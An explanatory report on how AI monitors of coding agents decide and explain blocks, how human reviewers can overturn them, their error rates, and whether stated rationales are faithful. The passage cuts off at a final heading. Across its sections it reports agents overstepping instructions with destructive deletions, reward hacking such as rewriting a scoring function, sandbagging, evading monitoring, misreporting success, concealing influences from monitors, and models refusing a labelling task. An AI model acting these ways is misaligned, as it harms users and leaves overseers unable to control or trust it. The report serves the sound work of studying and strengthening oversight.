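# Can human reviewers overturn an AI monitor's verdict using its stated reasons?

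## What a meaningful review of a monitor's verdict requires

An AI monitor is an AI system that judges another AI system's actions or a person's online posts, and allows them, blocks them or flags them for attention. Developers use monitors on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands) because agents act faster than people can check them, and online platforms use monitors on users' posts for much the same reason. Many monitors give a written reason with each decision, and many allow a person to reverse it. It is less clear whether the person can use that reason to tell a wrong decision from a right one.

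A small example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company about the monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code; local branches sit on one person's machine, remote ones on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The monitor would block that command, and the post gives the reason in one sentence: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Suppose that sentence reaches the user, who must now decide whether the deletion should run. (In the current product she would usually see less. Anthropic's documentation shows the name of a rule, such as "Production Deploy",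 or just the words "Blocked by classifier".)

The monitor's decision on this command is its verdict. Because it went against the command, it is also a flag, a verdict that something is not allowed or needs review. The sentence of explanation is the rationale. The user is the reviewer, a person who can uphold or overturn the verdict. In other settings the reviewer may have no connection to the case, such as an employee who handles appeals over deleted posts. Here the user knows the deciding fact, whether she meant the remote branches, which the monitor could only guess from four words.

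### The errors a reviewer can reach

If she did mean the remote branches, and nobody needs them any more, the monitor has produced a false flag, which is a flag on something acceptable. The opposite error is a miss, where the monitor lets something unacceptable through. Anthropic found that the monitor blocked 0.4% of the acceptable actions among 10,000 real ones from its employees' sessions, and let through 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

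A reviewer who sees only flagged actions can correct false flags but not missed dangerous actions. If we assume, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at those two rates the monitor flags 83 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, and lets 17 dangerous ones run. A perfect reviewer who checks every flag releases the 40 harmless actions and upholds the flags on the 83 dangerous ones. She can do nothing about the other 17, because they ran without a flag or a rationale and nobody was asked about them.

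Tuning a monitor moves errors between these two groups. Anthropic's monitor starts with a quick filter that would, by itself, block 8.5% of acceptable actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons about whatever the filter stops, and changes these figures to 0.4% and 17%. In the same 10,000 actions, that means some 800 fewer false flags and ten more misses. Many users would accept that trade, but no reviewer sees the ten extra misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated a loose remark from the user as permission, a mistake the user could have corrected.

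A reviewer who overturns a correct verdict can also cause the same damage as a monitor's miss. If the user allows a deletion that the monitor rightly stopped, the branches are still lost.

### Four properties of a rationale

Someone who calls a rationale "good" may mean that it is true, faithful, plausible or sufficient. A rationale can have some of these qualities and lack others, as small changes to the branch case show.

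A rationale can state true facts without showing that the verdict is right. For example, "The deletion cannot be undone" is true of the agent's command, but it is equally true of a deletion that the user has ordered by name, which the monitor's rules normally allow.

A rationale is faithful if it names what actually produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the monitor blocks every remote deletion, whatever the user wrote. A rationale about the vagueness of a user's request would then be true but unfaithful, since the monitor would still block her if she named each branch. Now suppose the monitor blocks a deletion because it mistakes an abandoned branch called "release-old" for the one that feeds the live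 product, and gives that reason. Although false, this rationale is faithful, and it is about the most useful one a reviewer could get because she can check the claim and see where the monitor went wrong.

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Researchers often measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the words a model highlights with the words people would have highlighted. Neither method examines how the model reached its answer. The rationale "These branches contain unmerged work" would make most engineers hesitate. But the monitor does not normally receive the output of the agent's commands, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, so it would have had little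 basis for that claim. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believes it is the model's real reasoning.

A rationale is sufficient if checking it settles the case, meaning the verdict is right if the stated facts are true and wrong if they are false. The first half requires the stated facts to include a ground, which is a fact or set of facts that is enough by itself to support the verdict. For systems of fixed rules, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an exact test, under which a set of facts suffices for a denial if every possible case that shares those facts is also denied. The second half fails whenever the verdict has another ground. In the paper's example, a family is denied public housing and truthfully told that its assets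 exceed the limit. The family also owns a suitable home, which bars it separately, so it would still be denied if it brought its assets under the limit.

To judge a single case, the reviewer needs sufficiency most. Whether the deletion should run depends on what she meant and who still uses the branches, not on how the monitor reached its verdict. *State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on the reasoning text that language models write before an answer, points out that such text can correspond to a valid proof without describing the computation behind the answer. A reviewer could still rely on such an argument if she could check its premises, but plausibility alone would give her no basis for a decision. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to repair the monitor, or when the verdict is wrong, since an unfaithful rationale hides the actual mistake.

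### Measuring whether review discriminates

Regulators and researchers often ask for "meaningful" human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the word for active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, as opposed to a formality. That definition, from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), becomes measurable with two rates:

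- the correct overturn rate, *c*, is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn;
- the wrongful overturn rate, *w*, is the share of right verdicts that reviewers overturn.

Review distinguishes right flags from false ones only if *c* exceeds *w*. To compute either rate, someone has to establish the right answers independently of both the monitor and the reviewer. The table gives both rates for invented reviewers who each see the same 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are false.

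| Reviewer | False flags overturned (of 20) | Right flags overturned (of 80) | *c* | *w* | *c* − *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Checks the evidence, no rationale | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Same evidence, rationale A | 14 | 16 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Same evidence, rationale B | 8 | 4 | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
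| Same evidence, rationale C | 15 | 8 | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

A reviewer who overturns every flag corrects all the false ones, and would look excellent in a report that gave only *c*. The coin-tosser overturns half of all flags, which could be mistaken for evidence of a bad monitor, but these decisions don't depend on whether a flag is false. The reviewer who checks the evidence overturns only 20 flags, and hers are the first decisions in the table that carry information about which flags were false.

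A rationale helps only if *c* − *w* is larger when the reviewer sees it than when she sees the same evidence without it. With rationale A, she corrects more false flags, but only because she becomes more willing to overturn any flag. Rationale B makes her more deferential to the monitor, and the share of false flags she overturns falls by more than the share of correct flags she overturns. Only rationale C improves her choice of which flags to overturn.

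Reviewers with and without the rationale need the same evidence, because a rationale often repeats part of the case, such as the command or the user's message. If the comparison group never saw that material, any gain may come from the evidence rather than the explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a perfectly rational reader who already has the case and the machine's recommendation would not change her decision after seeing an explanation derived from them. Real reviewers are short of time and overlook things, so a rationale may still help them by pointing to the line that matters. It may also contain a fact that the monitor had and the reviewer lacked, although giving the reviewer that fact alone might help as much.

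Failures unrelated to the rationale also affect the two rates. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list the preconditions for oversight: relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly, she must be capable of intervening, and the intervention must be feasible. If a reviewer has no power to overturn verdicts, her *c* and *w* are both zero. If she has that power but lacks the relevant facts, she can only guess, and her *c* will be close to her *w*.

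Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of monitoring as a problem in signal detection theory, which measures a judge's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the judge's tendency to give one of the two answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this separation is needed, though its judges were language models, not people. Five models checked recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of the work behind them. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, but as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged only by the errors it caught, that model would have seemed almost perfect with both the least and the most detailed accounts.

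The difference *c* − *w* is a simple version of what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, but it can change slightly when only the reviewer's readiness to overturn changes. A careful study would therefore also report *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*w*), where *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. By that measure, the reviewer does slightly worse with rationale A (1.37) than with no rationale (1.53).

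*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how often people override an AI system's advice when it is wrong and when it is right. Each of 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. Participants without explanations overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice and 30.1% of the right advice, a difference of 9.9 points. Participants with explanations overrode 37.7% and 25.4%, a difference of 12.3 points. The 2.4-point increase is too small to distinguish from chance, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

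Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three points, which a study that reported only accuracy could easily present as better judgment. But if *p* is the share of verdicts that are right, *c* the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer overturns, and *w* the share of right verdicts the reviewer overturns, then the reviewer's accuracy is *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. When *c* and *w* fall by the same amount, accuracy rises as long as *p* is above one half, so people who simply defer more to a mostly accurate machine will score better. Another feature in the experiment, which showed separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications, is a clearer example. It lowered *c* from 41.9% to 35.8% and *w* from 30.2% to 25.3%, so *c* − *w* shrank slightly even though accuracy rose slightly.

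By the same arithmetic, review can add errors even when *c* is higher than *w*. Review corrects a share (1 − *p*)*c* of all verdicts and wrongly overturns a share *pw*, so it reduces errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With advice that is right three times in four, *c* has to be more than three times *w*. The participants fell far short of that ratio. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, and in every version of the experiment they were correct less often (62% to 67%) than the advice.

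About two thirds of the 123 flags in the earlier example are right, so reviewers there would need a *c* a little over twice their *w* to reduce the number of errors. That calculation treats both errors as equally harmful. The ratio would have to be higher if it accounted for the difference in harm, because Anthropic says a false flag only makes the agent retry once, whereas wrongly releasing a deletion of remote branches can destroy other people's work.

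## How monitors of coding agents decide, explain and accept overrides

Coding agents used to ask their users before running almost every command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that approving so many leads them to stop paying close attention. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a monitor approves or blocks actions in the user's place. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent, Codex, that April. Sessions on three of Anthropic's paid plans now start in auto mode, so many users have little reason to look at a command unless the monitor blocks it.

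### From a command to a verdict in Claude Code

Claude Code sends only some actions to the monitor. In the March design, file reads, searches and narrow commands that the user had approved in advance ran unchecked. Edits inside the project folder also ran unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control. The monitor judged everything else, including web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the machine and most shell commands.

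For each of these actions, the monitor receives the user's messages, the commands the agent has issued and, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the project's standing instructions to the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands, and the output those commands return. The agent might otherwise lead the monitor to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved the action. The output can also include instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file.

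Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the monitor received the agent's messages and the outputs, it did worse on cases where agents overstepped their instructions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In the branch example, the monitor receives the words "clean up old branches", the command that listed the remote branches and the command that would delete them. It does not receive the resulting list, so it cannot determine which branches exist or how old they are.

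The monitor is a language model. In March, its quick filter output a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, to either block or allow a command. The filter was instructed to err towards blocking, and it wrote no reasoning. If it output "allow", the command ran. Otherwise, a reasoning stage received the same material with a different final instruction, to think the case through in writing. This stage checked the command against a list of block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then checked whether the user had authorised the action.

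Deleting remote branches falls under a rule called "Git Destructive", which the user can lift only by naming both the destructive operation and its target. "Clean up old branches" is too vague about both, so the user would have to say something like "delete the remote branches whose names start with old-". Users cannot lift the rules on Anthropic's separate list of unconditional blocks, which by default covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems.

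The reasoning stage's text explains why that stage blocked the command, but the quick filter leaves no explanation for its own decision. This matters little to a user contesting a block, since the reasoning stage could have released the command and didn't. It matters more to someone investigating misses. There is no reasoning to read when the filter misses a dangerous action. The reasoning stage does record its reasoning when it releases one, but the command runs before anyone could read it.

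### Who reads the reason

When the monitor blocks a command, Claude Code returns the denial and its reason to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent therefore reads the reason first. It might then delete only local branches, or ask the user which branches she meant. If it finds an acceptable alternative by itself, the user may never consider whether the block was right.

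This arrangement limits the disruption from false flags but makes them harder to notice. If the agent takes a slower route after a false flag, nobody contests the verdict, so a count of overrides will not include that flag.

Claude Code brings in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In March, Anthropic described this as stopping the model and escalating to the human. If a script is running the agent and no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead. By August, Anthropic was describing the escalation as a return to manual approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

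Random false flags would almost never trigger either limit. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of blocking three given acceptable actions in a row is about one in 16 million, and twenty false flags would take 5,000 acceptable actions on average. So when a person is called in, usually either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the monitor keeps missing the same fact. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second is more likely when the denials concern one destination, such as a company server that nobody has listed as trusted. By default, the monitor trusts only the project the agent is working in and the servers configured for it.

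Since version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, the monitor in most sessions rates each action on an internal severity scale and writes no explanation. The user usually sees only "Blocked by classifier" and has to judge the command without a rationale. In some sessions, the monitor writes a short explanation, which Anthropic advises users to treat as a hint about which destination or intent the monitor was missing. Users cannot choose which kind of monitor they get.

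The user may not see the command when reviewing a denial. The notice near the input box shows only the tool and the reason. A separate list of recent denials identifies each shell command by the agent's own description, which Anthropic withholds from the monitor. The agent might honestly describe a command as "Remove stale branches" even though its pattern also matches a colleague's current work. To check the pattern, the user has to find the command in the conversation.

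She can press a key in the list of denials to mark an action for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again. She can also say what she intends in an ordinary message, which the monitor will read. For a recurring problem, she can add a trusted destination or a standing exception. Each method gives the system something it lacked, either a fact about her company's computers or her consent. If the command falls under an unconditional block, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

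Claude Code also blocks an action if the monitor is unavailable or its response is unreadable, and the text beneath the command reports the fault. Such a block results from a technical failure, so it contains no judgment to overturn and shouldn't be read as a sign of danger.

### Auto-review and the limits of an override

Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets it edit files in one workspace but not use the network. It has to request permission to do anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's documentation, describes how a separate Codex agent can answer these requests instead of the user. OpenAI calls this second agent a "reviewer", but it is a monitor in this report's terms.

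Auto-review's monitor receives more context than Claude Code's. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant commands with their outputs, and the exact action the agent proposes. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the branch example, it could read the list of remote branches and perhaps find that one was in use. But it would also read whatever the agent had written about the deletion, so it is open to the kind of persuasion that Anthropic tried to rule out.

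| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Output of the agent's commands | Withheld, apart from a few added checks | Included where relevant |
| Agent's private reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| At the limit | User approves actions by hand | Codex warns the user and ends the turn |
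| Override of one denial | Agent learns that it may retry | One retry of the exact action, which the monitor reviews again |

Anthropic recently began giving Claude Code's monitor the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and checking whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

Auto-review returns a rationale with its decision. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent, which must then find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials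 and stopped to ask the user after three, so a person had to deal with three cases instead of 720. Those three were the denials for which the agent had found no other way forward, so they were not a random sample of all denials.

A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and select it from a list of up to ten recent denials. Her approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, so approval to delete twelve branches does not let the agent delete a thirteenth. Codex then adds a marker recording the approval, and the retry goes back through Auto-review. The monitor considers the marker but still follows its policy, and it can deny the action again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

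The user's decision is therefore evidence that the monitor weighs when it gives a second verdict. This could improve the outcome if the monitor blocks her mistakes more often than her corrections. Take the earlier reviewer who checked the evidence without a rationale (*c* = 60%, *w* = 10%). If the monitor then accepts 95% of her correct overrides and 70% of her wrongful ones (both figures are invented), her effective rates become *c* = 57% and *w* = 7%. The difference remains 50 points, but the ratio of *c* to *w* rises from 6 to about 8, so review corrects more errors for each one it adds. If the monitor repeated its original verdict every time, both rates would fall to zero. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the things OpenAI tracks, but they publish no figures on how often a second review rejects the user's override.

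The marker also works better for some mistakes than for others. If the monitor denied the deletion because it doubted that the user wanted it, her approval resolves that doubt. If it mistook an abandoned branch for the one that feeds the live product, her approval shows that she disagrees but doesn't correct the error. She would have to explain the error in a separate message, which she could do only if she knew the monitor had made it.

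### How often these monitors are wrong

The companies have tested their monitors on several kinds of case, and the results depend heavily on which cases they used.

| Monitor and date | Test cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | 0.4% of acceptable actions blocked |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% missed |
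| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a trial with paid testers | 11% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% missed |
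| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of planted instructions | 0.7% missed |

The auto mode miss rates of 17% and 7% come from different kinds of cases, so they should not be read as a fall from one to the other. The March cases came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help and went too far. Such actions are hard to recognise because they resemble ordinary problem-solving. The commands in the August trial were clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use. The test still gives good evidence that the changes helped. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

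The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-flag rate is based on far more cases, but all of them came from Anthropic's own staff. A company that had not yet told the monitor which servers to trust would probably see more false flags. Anthropic's August announcement contains no newer rate, and the 0.4% predates the switch to severity scores in most sessions.

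OpenAI's 0.9% figure is based on treating a user's approval as the right answer. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, so some of the denials counted as wrong may have been correct.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from differences between the agents rather than the monitors. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so Anthropic's monitor had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Auto-review, so OpenAI's monitor appears to have stopped many of them. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

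### How many flags are right

A user facing a blocked command wants to know how likely it is that the block is right. The error rates alone cannot answer that, because the answer also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If *q* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous actions the monitor flags, and *f* the share of acceptable actions it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

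*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

The table starts with the earlier example of 100 dangerous actions in 10,000, and later rows assume fewer. Every row uses the March rates (*r* = 83% and *f* = 0.4%). The number of dangerous actions is assumed throughout because nobody has published a reliable figure.

| Dangerous actions (assumed) | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Misses |
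|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |
| 50 | 41 | 40 | 51% | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% | 2 |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are acceptable in every row. With 50 dangerous actions, about half the flags are false. With ten, five in six are false, even though the monitor blocks only one acceptable action in 250.

In that last row, a user who released every blocked command without looking would correct 40 errors and cause eight. That would leave fewer errors overall, but the eight new ones would be all the dangerous actions the monitor had caught. Her policy is therefore better only if a dangerous action does less than about five times the harm of a false flag. Deleting a team's work obviously does far more harm than that, so a user can be right to take a flag seriously even when it is probably false.

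*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. These rates don't show what share of actions are bad, because a session can contain many actions. If each affected session had one bad action in a hundred, a 2% rate would mean two bad actions in 10,000. Some of this behaviour, such as a false claim that all the tests had been converted, would also not be grounds for auto mode to block an action.

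The number of denials doesn't show how often the monitor is right either. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But at a false-flag rate of 0.4%, a session in which the monitor checks 26 acceptable actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one false flag. Gusto's figure could therefore be the same whether its denials were all right or nearly all wrong.

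### Monitors that read finished logs

Other monitors, often called auditors, read the full log of a task after the agent has finished. They cannot block anything, so a false flag takes up a reviewer's time without delaying the agent, but the same arithmetic applies to their flags.

In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a collection of 10,919 logs for testing such monitors. The logs come from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR focused on reward hacking (exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

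The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 at detecting reward hacking and 0.91 at detecting sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad log as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless logs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

Those results may overstate how well the monitors perform. METR found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to misbehave and then removing mentions of the instruction from the model's reasoning. METR says such examples are often obvious.

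The share of a monitor's flags that are correct also depends on how common bad logs are. In the checked part of MALT, 62% of the logs contain a labelled behaviour. A monitor that caught 85% of bad logs and flagged 5% of harmless ones would be correct in 97% of its flags there. In a set of 10,000 logs of which 1% were bad, the same monitor would raise 85 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its flags would be correct.

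For *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in October 2026 with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added logs of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs when given a prompt close to METR's original.

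At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. A November news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the figures at 98% of reward hacking for GPT-5 and 71% to 81% of sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, a reviewer would read 5,000 flagged logs to confirm 2,000 problems. If the ratio refers to reward hacking at the 5% threshold, about 3% of the logs were bad. If misbehaviour were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

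Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible to use when catching nearly every case is very important.

Checking a flagged log can be a large task. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents, involved about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long. METR relied on AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000. It reported that the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. The rationale from such a model could repeat the agent's own excuse, and a human reviewer could not read the whole log to check.

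Anthropic's policy of withholding the agent's words would reduce that risk, but it would also make sandbagging harder to catch. In the MALT tests, METR found that access to the agent's reasoning was key to catching sandbagging, which often leaves no traces in the code, but made little difference to catching reward hacking, which usually leaves some.

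## Whether the stated reason is what produced the verdict

When Claude Code or Codex gives a reason for blocking a command, a user cannot confirm just by reading it that it describes how the monitor reached its verdict. A model can write a sensible reason for a verdict that something else produced. Researchers therefore test whether explanations are faithful by changing one detail of a case, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions that detail.

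### Planting a cue

Suppose a user writes "Delete the remote branches old-login and old-search". The request names both the operation and its targets, and the monitor allows the command. A tester then adds "Sorry for typos, I'm on my phone" to the request, which should make no difference, and submits the same command again. This time the monitor blocks it, with the rationale "The deletion is irreversible, and the user has not confirmed that the branches are merged."

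Both halves of that rationale are true, but they were also true in the original case, where the monitor allowed the deletion, so they cannot explain why the two verdicts differ. Only the sentence about the phone can explain the difference, and the rationale leaves it out. The user would probably respond by confirming that the branches are merged. That might get the command through, but the monitor could block her next request from her phone for the same unstated reason. The rationale "The user is typing on a phone and may have named the wrong branches" would have passed the test, and she could have answered it even if she thought it a poor reason.

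The tester's sentence is a cue (some papers call it a hint or a nudge). Over many cases, the test produces a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (changed verdicts whose rationale mentions the cue) / (all verdicts that the cue changed).

Cases where the verdict stays the same don't count, since the cue may have had no influence to report.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a careful tester runs each version several times. Suppose the monitor blocks the original command once in 20 runs and the version with the cue 12 times in 20. About 11 of the 12 blocks are due to the cue, although the tester cannot tell which 11. If only two of the 12 rationales mention the cue, most of them omit what caused the block.

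The test detects only influences that the testers thought to plant, so a monitor that passes with one cue may fail with another. An explanation can also mention a cue but be wrong about its role, for example when a remark described as irrelevant did change the verdict.

Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered models' answers with features of the prompt, such as the order of the answers in worked examples, and the models' explanations did not mention these features. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. If the answer stays the same after the change, the model was probably not relying on that text. They found that faithfulness varied by task and often declined in more capable models.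 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended Turpin's design to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models often left out hints that had clearly influenced them.

### How often explanations mention the cue

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions that each included a misleading hint, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B". When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference (21.8%).

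The 20.7% includes the many trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it is not a disclosure rate as defined above. Mehta's counts of outcomes give a better idea of how much influence went unreported. In the 3,819 trials with no instruction to disclose hints, the models gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint 382 times (10%). Some of those answers would probably have been wrong even without the hint.

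Mehta then told the models to check each question for hints and report any they found. In the main experiment, every response mentioned the hint. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, the models still reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). One model, asked to name the largest mammal, reported that "Blue Whale" stood out as the expected answer and that this could count as a hint.

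The 68.2% may be too high. A program counted the reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it could have counted a reply like "I notice no hints". At face value, though, the figure makes a reported hint very weak evidence of a real one. If half of all questions contained a hint, a report of one would raise the probability of a real hint from 50% to only 59%.

The same problem affects another of Mehta's findings. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of the ordinary trials it answered yes. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out. But the question was leading, as Mehta partly concedes. Models that report absent hints when told to look for them might also answer yes about hints they had not used or noticed.

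The instruction to disclose may also have made the answers worse. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not match the questions across the two groups, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who tells a monitor to list everything that influenced it should check its verdicts as well as its rationales.

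Many influences on a monitor would be less conspicuous than a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task, introducing the same irrelevant detail in two ways. They either mentioned it in passing in the prompt, for instance that an airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices, or instructed the model to act on it and conceal having done so. They gave a monitor based on GPT-5 each chain of thought and the exact detail to look for, and had it judge whether that detail had played a part. The table shows how often the monitor found the influence when the model's behaviour had changed.

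| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | In passing, with a prompt to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, patients and job candidates | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

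The instruction to hide the detail was often easy to detect because the models wrote about the instruction in their reasoning. A passing remark was usually harder to detect. In the everyday choices, the remark changed between 31% and 53% of answers, depending on the model, but the monitor detected it in only 16% of those cases. The exception was the choice of a library, where the models nearly always discussed the remark. Monitor error probably doesn't fully explain the low detection rates, because the monitor agreed with human labels in 88% of 120 cases. However, the monitor received only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, so the full text may have contained more mentions of the remark.

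The last column may matter most for monitors of agents. For everyday choices, the added prompt instructed the model to base its analysis on core factors such as price and timing, and to leave aside background details. Answers changed almost as often as before, but detection fell to 5%. A monitor's policy similarly specifies which rules and exceptions to consider, so the rationale will tend to discuss those, whatever produced the verdict. This is a reason not to treat a citation of a rule as proof that the rule decided the case, though it is an extrapolation, because Duzan and Cooper Stickland did not test monitors' policies.

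Influences show up more often in a model's chain of thought when the model has to reason to act on them. In one variant, the prompt left the model to infer that the airline's parent company had broken labour laws from several separate facts: a second company operated the airline, that company used a certain contractor, and the contractor had been fined for withholding overtime pay. The model had to link these facts to connect the fine with the airline, and much of that reasoning appeared in its chain of thought. On the same subset of cases, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Similarly, a monitor would probably have to write out some steps to discover that a deletion pattern also matches a colleague's branch, but it might react to a user's tone without writing anything about it.

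### Whether an omission makes a reason unfaithful

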